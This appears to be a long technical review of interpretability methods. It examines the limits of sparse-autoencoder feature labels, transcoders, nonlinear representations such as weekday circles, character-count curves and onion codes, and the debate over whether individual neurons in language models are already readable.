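A label can accurately describe the texts where an entry fires but poorly predict when it will fire. Specificity is the probability that the labelled concept is present when the entry fires, and sensitivity is the probability that the entry fires when the concept is present. Suppose 100 of 10,000 passages are about neuroscience, and an entry labelled "neuroscience" fires on 25 passages, 24 of them about neuroscience. Its specificity is 96%, but its sensitivity is only 24%. Suppressing the entry would have no effect on the other 76 neuroscience passages.

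In July 2024, Anthropic measured sensitivity for some of the Claude 3 Sonnet features that Templeton and colleagues had highlighted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated how relevant each concept was to each of 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens, on a scale from 0 to 10. The sample contained too few snippets about the Golden Gate Bridge to test that feature, so the measurement covered only the features for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions.

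All three features had earlier shown good specificity, but they did not fire on most snippets that contained their concept, even highly relevant ones. The brain sciences feature missed a passage on how nerve fibres regrow in the central nervous system, and the tourist attractions feature missed one on Angkor Wat. The test was fairly lenient, since one active token anywhere in the snippet counted as a detection.

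Other features were more sensitive, but some were less specific. The one that fired on the most brain science snippets seemed to represent descriptions of methods in studies of people. Some features also covered passages that others missed. For example, one fired near the word "brain", often where the brain sciences feature did not. Several features may therefore represent a topic together, as we would expect from splitting and absorption. These results are old and cover only three features, but the method is still useful. Researchers should collect test passages by looking for the concept, without using the entry.

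### Labels that describe the input but not the effect

A label based on what activates an entry may not describe what the entry does to the output. For example, an entry might fire on the word "Aunt" and make a name more likely to come next. Steering with it could then produce more names but not more text about aunts. This may be one reason features chosen for detecting a concept steered no better in the tests by Wu and colleagues.

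*Resurrecting the Salmon* tries to write labels that cover both when an entry fires and what it does to the output. The researchers give the language model that writes the labels example texts and a list of the tokens that the entry makes more likely, which they calculate by multiplying the entry's direction by the studied model's output matrix. This calculation includes only the entry's direct effect on the output, not its effects through later layers. The paper also scores a label by how well it predicts when the entry fires, so a high score is not evidence that the label describes the effect correctly.

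A label that describes a feature's effect on output needs a separate test. A researcher could steer with the feature on new prompts, then show a judge only the steered and unsteered responses and ask it to pick the correct label from several. If the judge does no better than chance, the label may still be useful for finding texts that activate the feature, but it is a poor basis for predicting the effect of an intervention.

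### Transcoders that take a different route

In Olah's toy model of an absolute-value layer, the transcoder reproduces the output by memorising a frequent combination of inputs. The incentive is the same as in absorption, and SAEs can make a similar mistake. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso cite earlier work on dictionaries that learn a "red triangle" entry in addition to "red" and "triangle". The mistake is more serious in a transcoder because each entry also implies which inputs produce which outputs.

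Comparing slopes reveals the difference. Around the memorised input 1, 1, 1, a change of 0.1 in any input changes the outputs as follows:

| Input raised by 0.1 | Change in the layer's outputs | Change in the memorised entry's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Second | 0, 0.1, 0 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Third | 0, 0, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |

The reconstruction is perfect at this point, but six of the nine slopes are wrong. In an experiment, the transcoder would predict an effect on one output that never appears there. To check for this in a real MLP, a researcher can move the input slightly along the directions of features from earlier layers and compare how the layer's output and the transcoder's output change. A large disagreement means the graph's edges are unreliable on that prompt, even if its error nodes are small.

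### Plausible features from random networks

A readable label is not strong evidence that a dictionary has avoided these faults. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found that automatic scores for labels fail to separate trained networks from random ones. A random transformer's activations still differ from word to word when it processes real text. A dictionary can therefore have an entry that fires on a particular word and has an accurate label, but the label describes a pattern in the text that the network has not learned to use.

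*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) left the language model unchanged and fixed either the dictionary's encoder or its decoder at random values. When the researchers used the five best entries to detect a concept, these dictionaries did only 3–8% worse than fully trained ones. Another version, in which the decoder's random directions could change only slightly, preserved the model's predictions about as well as an ordinary ReLU SAE and sometimes better. High scores on these tests therefore don't show that training has found the model's own directions.

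*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares such results to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Because the researchers deliberately did not correct for the number of tests, a standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result with an untrained version of the language model BERT. They trained a simple probe on its activations for 300 sentences from film reviews, and the probe had some success at predicting whether a sentence was positive or negative.

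They conclude that the deeper problem is non-identifiability, meaning that several explanations fit the same measurements. They argue that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty and test it against alternatives. The simplest alternative is the same network with random weights. For example, if training made no difference, a trained network would have a 1 in 20 chance of scoring higher than all of 19 copies with random weights.

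Méloux and colleagues call passing this test "a very low bar". Passing can show that a result depends on what the network learned, but an absorbed or hedged entry could also pass. When they applied a test of this kind to probes, it removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects considerably smaller.

### How much better training helps

Many of these faults may come from particular training methods rather than from dictionaries themselves. Matryoshka SAEs, for example, divide the dictionary into nested groups, each of which must reconstruct the activation without the entries outside it. A general entry in a small group can't rely on more specific entries outside the group to cover cases it misses, which reduces absorption. But a small group is effectively a narrow dictionary, so hedging gets worse.

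Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found that the two faults can partly cancel when the smaller groups count for less in training. On Gemma 2 2B, they trained dictionaries of 32,768 entries in five nested groups, with ten seeds for each setting. Giving each group about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one kept absorption low and worked better than both an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE on several tests. In one of these, the researchers ablate the entries for one class and check that the other classes are unaffected. Higher weights did better on a related test, in which they remove a misleading correlation, but they could not explain why.

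Gerasimov and colleagues also reduced seed instability. They pooled the entries of several dictionaries, removed near-duplicates and started a new dictionary from the entries that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable entries.

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) replaced the encoder throughout training with a search for the best strengths of the dictionary entries for each activation. Across four vision and language settings, agreement between training runs with different random seeds was 17.6% higher for the entries' directions and 35.9% higher for their strengths than the average for six SAE designs. The gain over the best of the six would be smaller, and searching separately for each activation takes more computation than running an encoder once.

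Their experiments on artificial data suggest why the search has to be part of training. With a nearly correct ReLU dictionary of about 3,000 entries, searching for better strengths afterwards raised their correlation with the true strengths from 0.83 to 0.98. With a badly learned TopK dictionary of about 12,000 entries, the search left the correlation at 0.02. This may help explain why Engels and colleagues gained so little from a better search with a fixed dictionary.

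When Choi and colleagues used their method from the start, it recovered the true features almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings. In these settings, agreement between seeds also correlated strongly with correctness, at 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for strengths. However, the researchers chose the active features independently of one another, so no feature was the parent of another. The results are good evidence that training can become more consistent, but they don't show how well the method works on the hierarchies that cause absorption.

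## Mismatches caused by computation that sparse linear features cannot express

If part of a model's computation has no short description in terms of one-dimensional features, training a better dictionary would not prevent these mismatches. A dictionary could reconstruct an activation well and have accurate labels, and intervening on one of its entries could still have an unexpected effect. Researchers disagree about how much of a language model's computation is like this, and work from 2026 has weakened the evidence for the best-known example.

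### The weak and the strong hypothesis

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, credit Lewis Smith with separating two versions of the linear representation hypothesis. In the weak version, networks represent some concepts as directions, while in the strong version they represent every concept that way. Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, considered the weak version well supported and the strong one probably false. He used the name "strong feature hypothesis" for the strong version combined with the claim that every direction has one simple meaning. If that hypothesis were true, a large enough catalogue of features would describe the model completely.

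Part of his argument is that researchers who search for directions find directions, so even thousands of successes provide little evidence about what the search misses. This is correct, and it applies directly to SAEs, which can return only directions.

Smith also argued that a system can act on something it does not represent anywhere. A chess program may choose a move because a search through many later positions favoured it, without storing that reason in any variable. This is a good objection to treating a catalogue of features as a full explanation, because the catalogue omits the procedure that uses the features. It is a weaker objection to the strong linear hypothesis, because each step of the search still has to store positions and scores, which could all be directions. Smith said he would be surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights.

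The strong hypothesis is hard to test while "feature" remains vague, because a defender can call any apparent exception a new kind of feature. A fair counterexample would be a structure that a model has been shown to use and that separate one-dimensional features describe badly.

### Steering around the week

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) proposed the circle of weekdays as such a structure. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. A location can be split into latitude and longitude, which may be roughly independent, but a circle can't be split this way because fixing a point's horizontal coordinate leaves only two possible values for its vertical one.

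An SAE could reconstruct the circle from two perpendicular directions, but it would need both for almost every day. The sparsity penalty favours many entries spread around the circle, because fewer are then active at a time. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped dictionary entries with similar directions and looked at the activations each group reconstructed. In both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found the days and months arranged in calendar order.

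To test whether models use the circle, they gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the activation's position on the circle to that of another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer. But finding a circle in a model doesn't show that the model can calculate with it, since GPT-2 has the circle and answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly.

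Coordinates show what goes wrong when a researcher treats "one day later" as a single direction. Number the days from Monday = 0 and place day n at (cos(2πn/7), sin(2πn/7)). Monday is then at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78), so the step from Monday to Tuesday is v = (−0.38, 0.78). If the model reads the day from the angle, adding v to each day has these results:

| Starting day | Correct next day | Position after adding v | Nearest day by angle |
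|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday | (0.25, 1.56) | Wednesday |
| Wednesday | Thursday | (−0.60, 1.76) | Wednesday |
| Thursday | Friday | (−1.28, 1.22) | Thursday |
| Friday | Saturday | (−1.28, 0.35) | Thursday |
| Saturday | Sunday | (−0.60, −0.19) | Friday |
| Sunday | Monday | (0.25, 0.00) | Monday |

The step moves three days forward by one, as intended, but leaves two unchanged and moves the other two back by one. Steering more strongly from Monday never gets past Wednesday, because the angle approaches that of v, about 116°, and the nearest day is Wednesday, at 103°. Researchers often average such steps to make a steering vector, but the average of all seven one-day steps is exactly zero because they form a closed loop.

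The correct operation is a rotation by θ = 2π/7, which takes (x, y) to (x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ). A researcher can detect the problem by calculating the one-day step from several starting days and comparing the results. If a single direction moved every day forward by one, the steps would all have a cosine similarity of 1, but neighbouring steps on this circle have a similarity of 0.62.

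### Whether the circle is one continuous feature

Seven separate features for the days of the week, arranged in a ring, would look much like one circular feature. In his July 2024 note for Anthropic, Olah suggested that if a model represents "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence for one continuous feature. Engels and colleagues found such a pattern in Mistral 7B, where "very early" moved a day's position towards the previous day and "very late" moved it towards the next.

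Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced these shifts but concluded that the model does not use them to represent time. In Llama 3.1 8B, clock times moved a day's position on the ring by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Steering the day's activation up to halfway towards a neighbouring day, in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change off the ring, along the direction that separates late times from early ones, shifted the prediction by one to two hours.

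Steering around the ring in layer 2 also had little effect near each day and a large effect between days, as if each day had its own activation plateau. The same kind of steering changed behaviour more smoothly in layer 28, close to the output, so a smooth result from late steering is weak evidence for a continuous feature.

Seven one-dimensional features may describe the weekdays quite well if Gupta and colleagues are right. But they found that the model's scores for weekday names account for much of the plateau pattern. Weekdays are also discrete, so the result may not carry over to a continuous concept such as colour.

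Another result weakens the idea that models use the circle for arithmetic. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?". The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February in later layers, rather than rotating a circle of months directly from August to February.

Researchers copied part of the activation from a month question into an ordinary addition problem. In over 60% of cases, the model then answered with the predicted sum or that sum plus 100, and it never answered with a month. Questions whose sums were 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but they produced different numbers. If the model had only rotated a circle of months, both would have produced the same number.

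The finding that the circle carries the identity of the starting day still holds, but this result shows that we cannot tell from a successful swap of one variable what the model does with that variable. The model does the addition with other circles, which have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, so multidimensional features remain part of the explanation. Feucht and colleagues steered answers about months, weekdays and hours with circles they had fitted to ordinary sums, although they had to make the circles' radius ten times larger than normal.

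### Counting characters along a curve

A continuous quantity gives stronger evidence for a multidimensional feature. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, which requires it to track how many characters are already on the line. The model's average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lay along a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variance took six dimensions. Researchers call such a curve, or a smooth surface, a manifold. A linear probe also explained 98.5% of the variance in the character count, so a probe's high accuracy does not show that a single direction represents the quantity.

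A straight line would make the model's next step difficult. To see the end of a line coming, it has to compare the count i with the line width k. If each were a point on a line, an attention head's score for the pair would be proportional to i × k. With a width of 50, the score would be 2,250 at 45 characters, 2,500 at 50 and 2,750 at 55, with nothing to mark the limit. On a circle with an angle δ between neighbouring counts, a head could rotate the count by three positions and compute

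score = cos((i + 3 − k)δ)

which peaks three characters before the limit. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that align the two curves with offsets like this. The model uses several heads with different offsets, because one of them alone responds similarly to 5 and 17 remaining characters. (An attribution graph with frozen attention would omit this comparison.)

Steering along the probe's direction can therefore mislead a researcher. It might raise the probe's estimate by ten characters while moving the activation off the curve that the heads read. The vector needed to add ten characters is also different at a count of 20 than at a count of 100. The successful intervention replaced the average activation for one count with the average for another, and doing this within the six-dimensional space was enough to change where the model broke the line.

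The curve's exact shape is hard to specify by hand. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compares ways of fine-tuning a model to break lines. Training on an idealised helix gave an average error of 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after training on the task itself. The helix may leave out geometry that the task needs, although the difference in error could also have other causes.

Sparse features can still describe the curve approximately. Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that each respond to a range of counts, such as 35–55 or 45–65, with two or three active at a time. Together, the ten features reconstructed the average activations closely, apart from mild kinks. The researchers found the curve through the features in an attribution graph, after making little progress with probing and patching alone.

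Sparse features split one quantity into many features and interactions, a drawback that Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax". The split also makes the effects of single-feature interventions hard to predict. If the 35–55 and 45–65 features are both active, suppressing the first may move the activation closer to those for longer lines rather than erase the count. The model would then break the line too early.

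### Codes that depend on magnitude

The clearest exception to linear features comes from much smaller networks. Csordás and colleagues trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), an older kind of network that reads a sequence one token at a time and stores the whole sequence in a single vector. The networks had to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens from a set of 30. The smallest networks represented each token's position by the magnitude of its vector, so every position could reuse the same 30 directions. The researchers compare these different magnitudes to the layers of an onion.

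As an illustration, suppose tokens in the first, second and third positions have sizes 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and a, b and c are the tokens' directions. The network stores the sequence "b, a, b" as

h = 1b + 0.1a + 0.01b = 1.01b + 0.1a

To repeat the sequence, the network outputs the token with the largest contribution, removes that contribution and continues with what remains. To replace the last b with c, a researcher has to add 0.01(c − b). Adding 1(c − b), the same direction at greater strength, changes the first token instead and gives "c, a, b". Removing the b direction erases both copies of b. No direction stands for "the third token is b", so no intervention along a single direction can test that hypothesis in isolation.

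Csordás and colleagues tried three kinds of intervention on the stored vector. The first looked for a separate linear subspace for each position, the second for each pair of neighbouring tokens, and the third changed a token at a learned magnitude:

| Size of the GRU's vector | One subspace per position | One subspace per pair | Onion intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
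| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

A network with 64 dimensions cannot give all 270 combinations of token and position their own perpendicular direction, which may be why it reuses directions. Larger networks had enough room for linear subspaces and used them. The network must also read the onion code in sequence, removing the tokens stored at larger magnitudes before it can read the smaller ones. Csordás and colleagues suspect that similar codes could arise in transformers, which must fit many features into a limited residual stream, but they did not test this.

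### What Olah's definition covers

Olah revised his definition of linearity after researchers found circular features. The revised definition has two conditions, addition and scaling, and a circle can meet both. Under this definition, each point on a circle or curve defines a ray from the origin. Moving along the ray changes how strongly the feature is present, and changing the angle changes what the feature represents.

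| Finding | Features combine by addition | Length represents intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | Yes. Earlier text mostly shifts all seven days together and preserves their arrangement | Largely. The position moves towards the centre when a prompt is uncertain about the day |
| Character counts | Yes. The model adds the characters remaining and the next word's length in nearly perpendicular subspaces | Yes, if length represents confidence in the count, as Gurnee and colleagues propose |
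| Onion code | Yes. The stored vector is a sum of token vectors | No. A change of length changes which position the token occupies |

The definition therefore covers weekdays and character counts, but not the onion code. For those it covers, researchers can keep most of their methods if they intervene on the whole subspace. Olah wrote that if representations were not linear in his sense, it would be "back to the drawing board" for questions such as how to interpret weights. The nonlinear part of an SAE's error could contain codes like the onion code, but an SAE's own mistakes can also produce nonlinear error, so finding it is not evidence of such codes.

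Olah also warned against treating everything outside a feature's main dimensions as noise. The vectors for nearby points on a curve are almost parallel, and if a model's computation depends on distinguishing them, the curve may bend into further dimensions. Patching only the two or three dimensions that give a clear plot could then remove the detail that separates a count of 42 characters from a count of 43.

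### Connections that look important but do nothing

Superposition also makes the connections between features hard to interpret. The weight from a source feature to a later target feature measures how far the source's output direction overlaps with the direction the target reads. Unrelated directions overlap too, which can produce an interference weight, a large connection between features that are never active together.

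Suppose a feature for Thai recipes has a weight of 0.4 to a later feature for assembly code. The two are never active on the same text, so the connection never affects the model's normal behaviour. A researcher who reads the weights would wrongly predict that suppressing the recipe feature reduces the code feature. But steering with the recipe feature on a page of code makes both active at once, and the connection then strengthens the code feature, a side effect that doesn't occur on normal text.

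Co-activation statistics can filter out many of these weights. If aₛ and aₜ are the strengths of the source and target, and w is the weight between them, one adjusted weight is

w′ = w × (average of aₛaₜ) ÷ (average of aₜ)

The adjusted weight, w′, is the original weight multiplied by the source's average activation when the target is active, with stronger target activations counting for more. A weight of 0.1 becomes 0.5 if the source's average activation is 5. For the recipe and code features, w′ is zero.

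The filter also removes some real connections. If one feature completely suppresses another, the two are never active together, and w′ is zero even though the connection matters. A strict filter could therefore delete the link between familiar names and the "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The sample used to calculate the averages can also miss rare combinations.

Other harmless connections pass the filter. In the character-counting model, the vectors for neighbouring counts are similar. As counts get further apart, their vectors point partly in opposite directions, then become similar again. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern "ringing" and compare it to interference weights. Ringing gives an attention head unwanted matches between counts and line widths that often occur together, so filtering by co-activation alone would not remove these matches. The softmax, which turns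 attention scores into weights, makes them mostly harmless. If the right match scores 8 and an unwanted one scores 3, their attention weights are 99.3% and 0.7%.

### Non-linear maps that fit too much

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that interchange interventions can match almost any algorithm to almost any network if they allow non-linear translations, which researchers could try for codes like the onion. In the paper's setup, a reversible function φ converts each layer's activation into new coordinates, and each variable of the algorithm has its own group of coordinates. After swapping one group, the researcher applies the inverse of φ to turn the result back into an activation.

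The proof requires that different inputs produce different activations, and that the later layers can produce each possible output, given a suitable activation. The algorithm must also give the same answers as the network on ordinary inputs.

Roughly, the first condition allows φ to identify the input and calculate the algorithm's variables itself. Suppose a network maps the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 to the activations 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.9. A flexible enough φ can map 0.1 and 0.9 to "equal" and the others to "different", even if the network never compared the two digits. The second condition ensures that, after any swap, inverting φ gives an activation that makes the network output the algorithm's answer. The researcher then attributes φ's computation to the network.

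In practice too, non-linear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the Mary and John task with language models whose weights were random. They also matched the algorithm to the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do the task. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the framework behind these tests, warns against "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings, and an unrestricted φ permits such stories.

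Linear maps would miss the onion code, so one option is to measure how complex a map must be to produce a perfect match. The required complexity fell as the Pythia models trained, so comparing trained and random networks at each level of complexity is informative. However, there is no principled way to decide when a map is too complex, which is the dilemma in the paper's title.

A researcher can also restrict the map to a specific non-linear mechanism. Csordás and colleagues chose the form of their onion intervention after seeing the small networks' gates close gradually. When they fixed the scaling terms, its accuracy on one of those networks fell from 87% to 21%. But the intervention also reached 94% on the largest networks, which store positions in separate linear subspaces, so its success alone can't establish that a network uses an onion code. The case that the small networks use one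 also depends on the failure of the linear interventions.

An over-flexible map is less likely to match predictions about a different task by accident. Feucht and colleagues fitted linear subspaces separately to ordinary sums and to questions about months, weekdays and hours. They then copied the result of "6 + 8 =" into a month question, and the model tended to answer "February". Such transfers worked at least 40% of the time for all three kinds of question, and for months about as often as the model answers normally. A map that only stored the answers to month questions would give no reason to expect these transfers to work, so researchers who propose a non-linear map should test it on a task they didn't use to fit it.

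## Whether neurons, weights or text leave less unexplained than learned features

Besides learning sparse dictionaries, researchers can study a model's own neurons, split up its weights, train a new model with few connections, or translate activations into text. Reconstruction error can't rank these methods, because an MLP's neuron activations reproduce its output exactly, which gives neurons an FVU of zero even if nobody understands any of them. It is fairer to compare how much of the model's behaviour remains when researchers keep only a manageable number of units, and how often changing those units has the predicted effect.

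### The V-shape neuron and recursive generalization

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, argues in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026) that a network's own neurons and circuits are readable, so researchers don't need to untangle them with a dictionary of learned features first. He presents this as a working hypothesis.

Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He and many other researchers took it as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. He now thinks it detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with a car seen at an angle. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the noses of bullet trains and the corners of pool tables, while round shapes inhibit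 it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it does not fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

These extra cases make the V-shape label better than "cats and cars", which gives no reason to expect a response to a pool table. However, they show only what activates the neuron. Suppressing it should also make the model worse at recognising bullet trains if later layers use it as a sign of a V-shaped outline, but not if they use it as a sign of cats or cars. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

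Cammarata's general explanation is recursive generalization, in which a neuron branches out during training from one pattern to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Under superposition, a neuron would instead combine unrelated things because they rarely occur together.

Under either explanation, suppressing the "iy" neuron also affects "do it yourself". If recursive generalization is the cause, such side effects should be easier to anticipate, because a researcher can look for them among patterns related to the main one.

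Cammarata also withdraws a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019. A car feature in InceptionV1 seemed to spread over several dog neurons, and they assumed that later neurons read it back out. He now reports that nothing reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind. This argues against superposition more directly than the V shape does, because it concerns how the network uses the signal. But the evidence comes from one image model, and Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can learn superposition, so how much of it language models use is a separate question.

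He blames InceptionV1's architecture for its unreadable last layer. Almost none of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret in the original network. After he retrained it with later architectural improvements, on the same data and at the same size, he could easily interpret 99–100% of them. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that neurons in the smaller versions did not mix unrelated things but were coarser. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for all cars, where a larger one had several for specific kinds.

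### What the audits counted

The figures that attracted most attention come from language models:

| Audit | What the auditors rated | Criterion | Share that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Neurons of GPT-2 XL | An automatic label predicts the neuron's activity, by the most generous measure | 1.7% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | 500 random neurons of GPT-2 XL | One main meaning | About 70% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Neuron poles of Qwen3-32B | One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |
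| The same | The same | Two related jobs | About 7% |
| The same | The same | Not yet understood | About 2–4% |

A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron. Neurons in many recent models, including Qwen's, multiply two readings of the residual stream x:

h = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

The SiLU function leaves large positive values almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into roughly zero, so g·x works as a gate. The other factor in h can be positive or negative. The neuron adds h times a fixed vector w to the residual stream, moving it in the direction of w when h is positive and −w when h is negative, so positive and negative activations can serve different functions.

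Counting poles is therefore more lenient than counting neurons. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, both poles meet the criterion in only 81% of neurons. Even in those neurons, the two poles may have different jobs.

The change from 1.7% to 70% or 90% also reflects a change in criterion, as thezvi notes in *I Can See Everything*. The 2023 score was the correlation between a neuron's actual activations and those GPT-4 predicted from its label. The 2026 audits rated whether the things that activate a neuron belong together. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that most neurons scored poorly in 2023 partly because many don't correspond to any human concept.

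A neuron can easily pass the newer criterion and fail the older one. Suppose that, on 1,000 tokens, a neuron activates at 10 on ten tokens about ships, at 2 on 390 tokens about other things, and at 0 on the rest. The label "ships" predicts 10 on the ten ship tokens and 0 elsewhere. The correlation between the predicted and actual activations is 0.69, below the threshold of 0.8 that OpenAI's researchers used for a good label. But someone who looked only at the strongest activations would conclude that the neuron responds specifically to ships.

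Cammarata writes that the number of neurons with "one job" depends on how far the auditor goes into the weak activations and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also activates weakly on voyages in general and on steam engines. Some neurons appeared to have extra jobs because the tool looked only at earlier text, and so missed that a neuron was detecting that "boat" was about to come next. In small samples that he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations were considered.

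The sampling error for 500 neurons is only about 4 percentage points either way, so the 70% figure depends much more on the auditors' judgement than on which neurons they sampled. An independent team would have to rate the same neurons under a written rule to show how much that judgement varies.

Automatic scores do not settle the matter either. *DUNE* (2026) splits neurons in the small model Gemma 3 270M into subunits that fire on narrower patterns, such as sports scores or cell biology. Neuron 543 responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, but its label scored 0.93. Neuron 139 responds to web styling and conversational prose, and its label scored 0.64. Cammarata would expect a small model to have coarse neurons, so these cases do not refute his figure for a model over a hundred times larger, although web styling and conversational prose are hard to describe as one coarse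 concept.

The audit percentages all measure how often a person or a language model found a unifying description for a neuron, not how often interventions succeeded. Such a description may not predict what happens when someone switches the neuron off.

### Nanda's objections

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the essay interesting but not an important change to the field's overall picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that he thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic (having multiple unrelated meanings).

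The first objection is hard to dismiss, because a sufficiently abstract description can fit almost any set of examples. People see the connection between "do it yourself" and "iy" only after they have seen the intermediate step. A fair test would fix the description first and then use it to predict the neuron's response to new text.

Cammarata gives examples where a closer look revealed a real pattern. One neuron in a frontier model fired mostly on "pr", but also on web addresses in Base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits) and on some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses, they contained "pr" words. This is better evidence than a clever label because the decoded text might not have contained "pr" words.

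Hindustan Times reports that Nanda also worries that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they have missed nothing. For example, a neuron that detects pointed objects could have a dangerous role when it fires together with an unrelated neuron, such as one for socks. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which form about 47 billion pairs, and even accurate labels for every neuron would not describe what any pair does together.

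This also explains why estimates of what researchers understand can differ so much. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a top model's inner workings. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, because identifying a neuron's main function is a small part of explaining how the model uses that neuron.

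Cammarata responds to the problem of combinations by arguing that explanations constrain each other, like answers in a crossword, so understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding one important part of it. He also suggests that a map of the whole network might be most of what interpretability needs, but calls this stronger idea highly speculative. Goodfire's companion paper offers the more useful response because it tests neurons by changing them.

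### Switching neurons off

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They ask what a neuron does in circuits rather than whether the texts that activate it look alike.

The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neuron activations to zero on every token, the model's loss rose by 2.9%.

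This modest rise corresponds to training with about 56% of the compute, using the earlier illustrative exponent, where loss is proportional to compute^−0.05. For comparison, GPT-4 with a 16-million-feature dictionary inserted was as good as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The two results come from different models and different replacements. Tigges and colleagues kept the surviving neurons at their exact values, while a dictionary has to approximate the activation.

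Next, the researchers traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the results into "modes". Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the others. For example, a neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. By this account, suppressing a neuron will usually disturb one computation, though on some prompts that computation will be the rare one.

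The researchers then had AI agents write descriptions of the neurons and tested these in three ways. In one test, a judge model given a description could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy contrast, and many neurons fire rarely. If a neuron fires in one passage in a thousand, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't, only about 2% of the judge's positive predictions will be right.

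The agents also wrote new passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture what activates the neurons. The researchers changed the text rather than the activations, so the test used only activations that text can produce.

In the test most relevant to interventions, the researchers switched off a neuron, which damages the model's predictions, and then inserted activations that a judge had predicted from the neuron's description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that a restoration could repair. The share of all the damage would be lower. For example, if switching off the neuron raises the loss by 0.010 and the best possible restoration lowers it by 0.008, the simulated activations lower it by about 0.0058, or 58% of the total increase.

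These tests concentrate on strong activations, which Tigges and colleagues define as those above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. They found that strong activations carry most of a neuron's downstream influence, and that descriptions were less precise for weaker ones. The neuron equivalent of dark matter is therefore the many weak activations, which each have little effect but together account for the 2.9%.

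### More neurons in larger models

The sparsity result came from one model, and the researchers did not touch a "shared" expert that is active on every token. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models, with the permitted rise in loss fixed at 2.9%:

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
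| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
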